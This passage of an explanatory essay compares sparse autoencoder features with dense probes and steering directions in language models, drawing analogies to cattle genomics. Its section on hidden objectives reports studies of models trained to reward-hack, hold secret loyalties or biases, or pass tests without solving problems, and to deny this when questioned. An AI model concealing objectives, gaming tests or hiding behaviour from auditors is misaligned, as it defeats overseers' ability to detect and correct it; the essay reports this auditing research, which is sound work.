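| Property to detect | AUROC of one feature | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.99 | Mentions of living rooms |
| A connection with Italy | 0.99 | Italian concepts |
| Text written by ChatGPT | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |
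| Headline from Obama's presidency | 0.78 | Strings of numbers |
| Ungrammatical sentence | 0.76 | Ungrammatical text |

The first two properties resemble a trait with one major gene. Harmful intent is more polygenic, since the DeepMind team needed about 20 features to fit it. For harassment, Tillman and Mossing found that ten features were competitive with plenty of training examples. Across their tasks, about 1,000 features worked best, though the exact number made little difference, much as French predictions stopped improving at around 200 loci. A thousand features is only 0.2 per cent of the autoencoder's total, but too many for anyone to read as an explanation of why a monitor raised an alarm.

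A high score from one feature does not prove that the model represents the property in one place. The feature that detected ChatGPT's writing did well because, in that dataset, ChatGPT's texts usually ended in a full stop and people's texts often ended in a space. Counting features shows how widely the predictive information is spread in a particular set of texts, and some of that information may have nothing to do with the property.

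The count also depends on the autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common faults. In feature splitting, the autoencoder divides one concept among several features. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for harassment, while a larger one has separate features for insults, threats and slurs, so the count would rise although the language model had not changed. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. A feature for cities might stay inactive in a text about Paris because a feature for Paris is active instead, so an inactive feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

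Geneticists had a similar problem when neighbouring markers shared the effect of one gene. They could group markers by position on the chromosome, which doesn't depend on the chip used. Autoencoder features have no fixed order, so researchers who want a stable count would have to repeat it with autoencoders of different sizes and from different training runs.

Additional features would also have to improve detection on new data. Heindrich and colleagues found that adding features kept improving detection of answerable questions on the original dataset. On other datasets, combinations of features did no better than the best single feature, and sometimes did worse.

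## What interpretable features offer beyond detection

A developer can train a dense probe only for a trait that somebody has already named, because the probe needs labelled examples. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers can search them for traits nobody had thought of. Researchers have also tried to use these features to change a model's behaviour and to find out what a probe responds to.

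### Discovering an unknown concept

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In the studies where autoencoders did badly, researchers chose a concept in advance and tried to detect it in texts or make a model express it. The good results came from studies in which researchers were trying to find the relevant concept. That concept could be familiar, such as surprise, as long as the researchers could not have said beforehand that it was the one they needed.

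Their main example is a method for finding out what makes people click on headlines. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the features that best predict the number of clicks, and ask a language model to describe what each feature responds to. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, including simply asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

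Researchers applied the same approach to chatbot training data in which people choose the better of two answers. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability, which a developer might never have thought to label.

Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. A feature that misses half of all headlines about protests would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest the hypothesis that mentions of protests are linked to clicks. Researchers can then mark every headline that mentions a protest and test the hypothesis without using the feature.

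Geneticists do much the same when they scan a genome for QTL. They have measured the trait but do not know which stretches of DNA affect it, and they can check each candidate in new animals. Breeders still have to choose the trait first. Variants that kill embryos with two copies are a partial exception. If 5 per cent of chromosomes carry a particular segment and calves inherit it at random, about 25 of every 10,000 calves should have two copies. If none do, the segment probably carries a lethal variant, even if nobody has recorded a disease.

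Features can also suggest how a model reaches an answer. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, a model ended the first line of a couplet with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by altering the activations.

### The search for a hidden objective

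Developers would most like to discover objectives that a model conceals. In 2025 Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could do this. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in how answers are graded, and not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

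An exercise with four teams cannot show how much each tool contributes, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to investigate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. This agent uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. It also found behaviours that Anthropic described in its published assessment of Claude 4, so conversation alone can lead to discoveries.

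Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

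With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools, which did not use activations, raised this to 51.6 to 58.0 per cent. In these tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts that made the target continue a text, write the user's next message or finish an answer begun in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of target.

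The features did help with one version, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without features and 8 of 16 with them. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and a few large differences could arise by chance among 56 models. Three other tools did better on the same version, with 14 or 15 successes each.

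A relevant feature was not always enough for the agent to identify a model's behaviour. One model had learned to write programs that passed particular tests without solving the general problem. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

These results are awkward for Peng and colleagues' argument, because the agent did not know what it was looking for. But in their successful examples, researchers could rank features by how well they predicted a measured outcome, such as clicks. The agent had no such outcome, so it had to guess which of the strongest features on 50 generic prompts mattered.

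*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers could compare texts showing a hidden objective with ordinary texts. They gave models objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then removed the part of the activations that features from a panel of other models could explain, trained an autoencoder on the rest, and ranked its features by how much more active they were in texts showing the objective than in ordinary ones. The texts that most strongly activated the top features named the dessert. But the researchers already had conversations in which the model recommended it, so an attentive reader could have noticed it there too.

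Behaviours that researchers implant may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring behaviours by changing a prompt and recording whether the behaviour changed. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a function that returns a random number. The programmer had named its two inputs "max" and "min", although the result could be larger than "max". The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

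They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. The agent could read the conversation and, in some runs, look up the 15 strongest features for up to 32 tokens at a time. The features did not improve its predictions, and neither did two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. All three had helped in earlier tests with implanted behaviours.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Similarly, geneticists may know that a marker accompanies high milk yield without knowing whether changing the marker would change the yield.

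### Changing behaviour by adding a direction

To change a model's behaviour directly, researchers can use steering, which alters the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is again the list of activations, d is a direction and α is the strength of the change. The direction can come from a single autoencoder feature. In 2024 Anthropic steered a chatbot with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot brought up the bridge in most answers.

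A dense direction can serve the same purpose. The simplest is the difference in means, which is the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. Like a probe, it needs labelled examples and generally uses every activation.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scored 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. A 0 on any rating made the overall score 0.

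| Method | 2B model, layer 10 | 2B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Dense direction trained to detect and steer | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| One autoencoder feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
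| Weights of a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the desired answers. The difference in means beat a single feature at every layer, but only slightly at the later layer of each model. Both did far worse than asking the model to include the concept. Wu and colleagues think the features did poorly partly because the 500 concepts came from the features' automatic descriptions, which are often shallow.

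The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting these concepts but one of the worst for steering. A small example suggests why. Suppose a concept raises the first of two activations by 1, and both also contain the same random amount n, which varies from text to text. Texts without the concept then have activations (n, n), and texts with it have (n + 1, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly because subtracting the second activation removes the random variation. But adding those weights to (n, n) gives (n + 1, n − 1), a combination that never occurs in these texts. The difference in means between texts with and without the concept is (1, 0), the change the concept makes.

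Breeders would have the same problem if they tried to edit the markers they select on. When they choose a calf for its markers, they also get the nearby genes that affect milk yield. Editing only the markers in an embryo would leave those genes unchanged. Selection can work with markers that merely accompany the causes, but editing has to change the causal variant. To edit out the pig stress gene, breeders would have to change the one DNA letter in RYR1 that causes the condition.

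### Choosing better features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that earlier studies had often steered with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the model's input, others mainly affect the words it produces next, and few do both. In Gemma 2, the first kind is common in early layers and the second in later ones.

Arad and colleagues strengthened a feature in an early layer that was active on the word "primary", and the model eventually repeated "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Strengthening a feature in a later layer that promoted the word "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. To tell the two kinds of feature apart, they strengthen each feature once on a neutral prompt and measure how much more likely the model becomes to write the words associated with it. They call this the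 output score.

They then repeated the AxBench test on the 9B model and kept only features with high output scores:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One feature, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| One feature, output score at least 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| One feature, output score at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
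| Difference in means, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement. But their scores were already much higher than Wu and colleagues' before they selected any features, perhaps because they drew different instructions for the test. In their own setup, selecting features raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

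The selected features also cover fewer concepts. In a separate sample from all layers, even the threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of features. The difference-in-means scores are averages over all the concepts in the benchmark, including those that are hard to steer towards. Someone who needs a concept that selection removed can still calculate a difference in means for it, but has no suitable feature.

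*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose the features. It matched features to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several of the sites, these features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still worked better. Its results had also improved with the new concepts, so some of the gain in feature steering probably came from simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

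Both replies show that features can steer better than AxBench suggested, but neither shows that features are better than dense directions in a matched comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study that tried to control which language a model answers in. A difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. That comparison was not fully matched, because the two methods used different layers.

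Newer work moves single-feature steering closer to the dense approach. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. When an autoencoder has split a concept, the features with directions similar to a dense probe's tend to steer about equally well. The paper proposes including these related features, much as French breeders improved their predictions by accepting more loci.

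Even successful steering does not prove that a model normally uses the steered direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a previously inactive pathway. Similarly, if every animal in a herd has working copies of the myostatin gene, the gene explains none of the differences in muscle between them, yet disabling it through gene editing would make an animal more muscular.

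### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are dense directions that researchers can use to monitor a trait and to change it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait in one set of answers and suppress it in another, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Researchers still have to name the trait, but they don't have to collect and label examples by hand.

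Suppose a model's average activations are (3, 1, 2) when it flatters the user and (1, 0, 2) when it is frank. Subtracting the second from the first gives the vector for flattery, (2, 1, 0). If the activations for a new answer are (2, 1, 5), multiplying each number by the matching number in the vector and adding the results gives a flattery score of 5. To make the model franker, a developer could subtract half the vector from the activations, which changes them to (1, 0.5, 5) and halves the score to 2.5.

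Developers can also use the vectors to study unwanted effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, some began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the training had shifted the models along a direction for "evil", and persona vectors predicted such changes in personality. The direction affected behaviour as well as indicating it, since adding it produced bad behaviour and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour.

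The method is harder to use when a model refuses to act out a trait, because researchers lack examples of it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model can sometimes be used instead. It also finds that some pairs of traits interfere with each other when researchers steer towards both at once.

Breeders cannot add a dense direction to an animal, since nobody can edit thousands of variants at once to match a prediction. Their closest equivalent is selection, in which they use the same marker effects to rank calves and, by breeding from the best, to shift the whole herd over several generations.

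Selective breeding and steering can both have side effects. The fertility of US Holsteins fell while breeders were selecting for milk. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method tested. A developer can at least undo steering by no longer adding the direction, whereas breeders would need generations to reverse their changes.

### Finding out what a probe has learned

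A probe can perform well because of an accidental pattern in its training data. Named features can help reveal this by letting a researcher calculate how much each one contributes to the probe's score. Suppose a probe that detects machine-written text gives an essay a score of 1.9. A feature for full stops has a strength of 4, and the dot product of its direction with the probe's weights is 0.4, so it contributes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. A feature for formal vocabulary contributes the other 0.3. The researcher would suspect that the probe was mostly responding to punctuation.

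Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case of this in the feature that identified ChatGPT's texts by their final full stops. Punctuation seemed an unlikely sign of who had written a text, so they checked how the texts ended. This accidental pattern mattered a great deal because their probes used only the activations at the last token.

They then found that they could have discovered the problem without an autoencoder. They ran an ordinary dense probe, trained on the same data, over 2.8 million tokens from a general collection of texts, and the tokens it scored highest were also mostly punctuation.

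Features still have some practical advantages for this kind of check. Public websites already describe many of them, so a researcher does not have to search millions of tokens. Features can also separate clues that a dense probe combines into one score. If a probe relied on both punctuation and formal vocabulary, its highest-scoring tokens might reveal only the stronger clue.

But the descriptions of features can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified text connected with Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who trusted that description might have rejected a sound probe. Features also cannot reveal an accidental correlation in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

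The researcher still has to test the suspicion, however it arose. In the ChatGPT case, they could remove the final full stop or space from every text, retrain the probe and see how well it performed.

Genomic predictions can depend on a similarly incidental cue, since some markers help only by indicating which bull fathered a calf. Geneticists detect this by testing predictions on more distant relatives. The cue is often still useful to breeders, because the next calves usually have relatives in the reference population too. A developer has less reason to expect the next machine-written text to end in a full stop, especially if its author knows about the probe.
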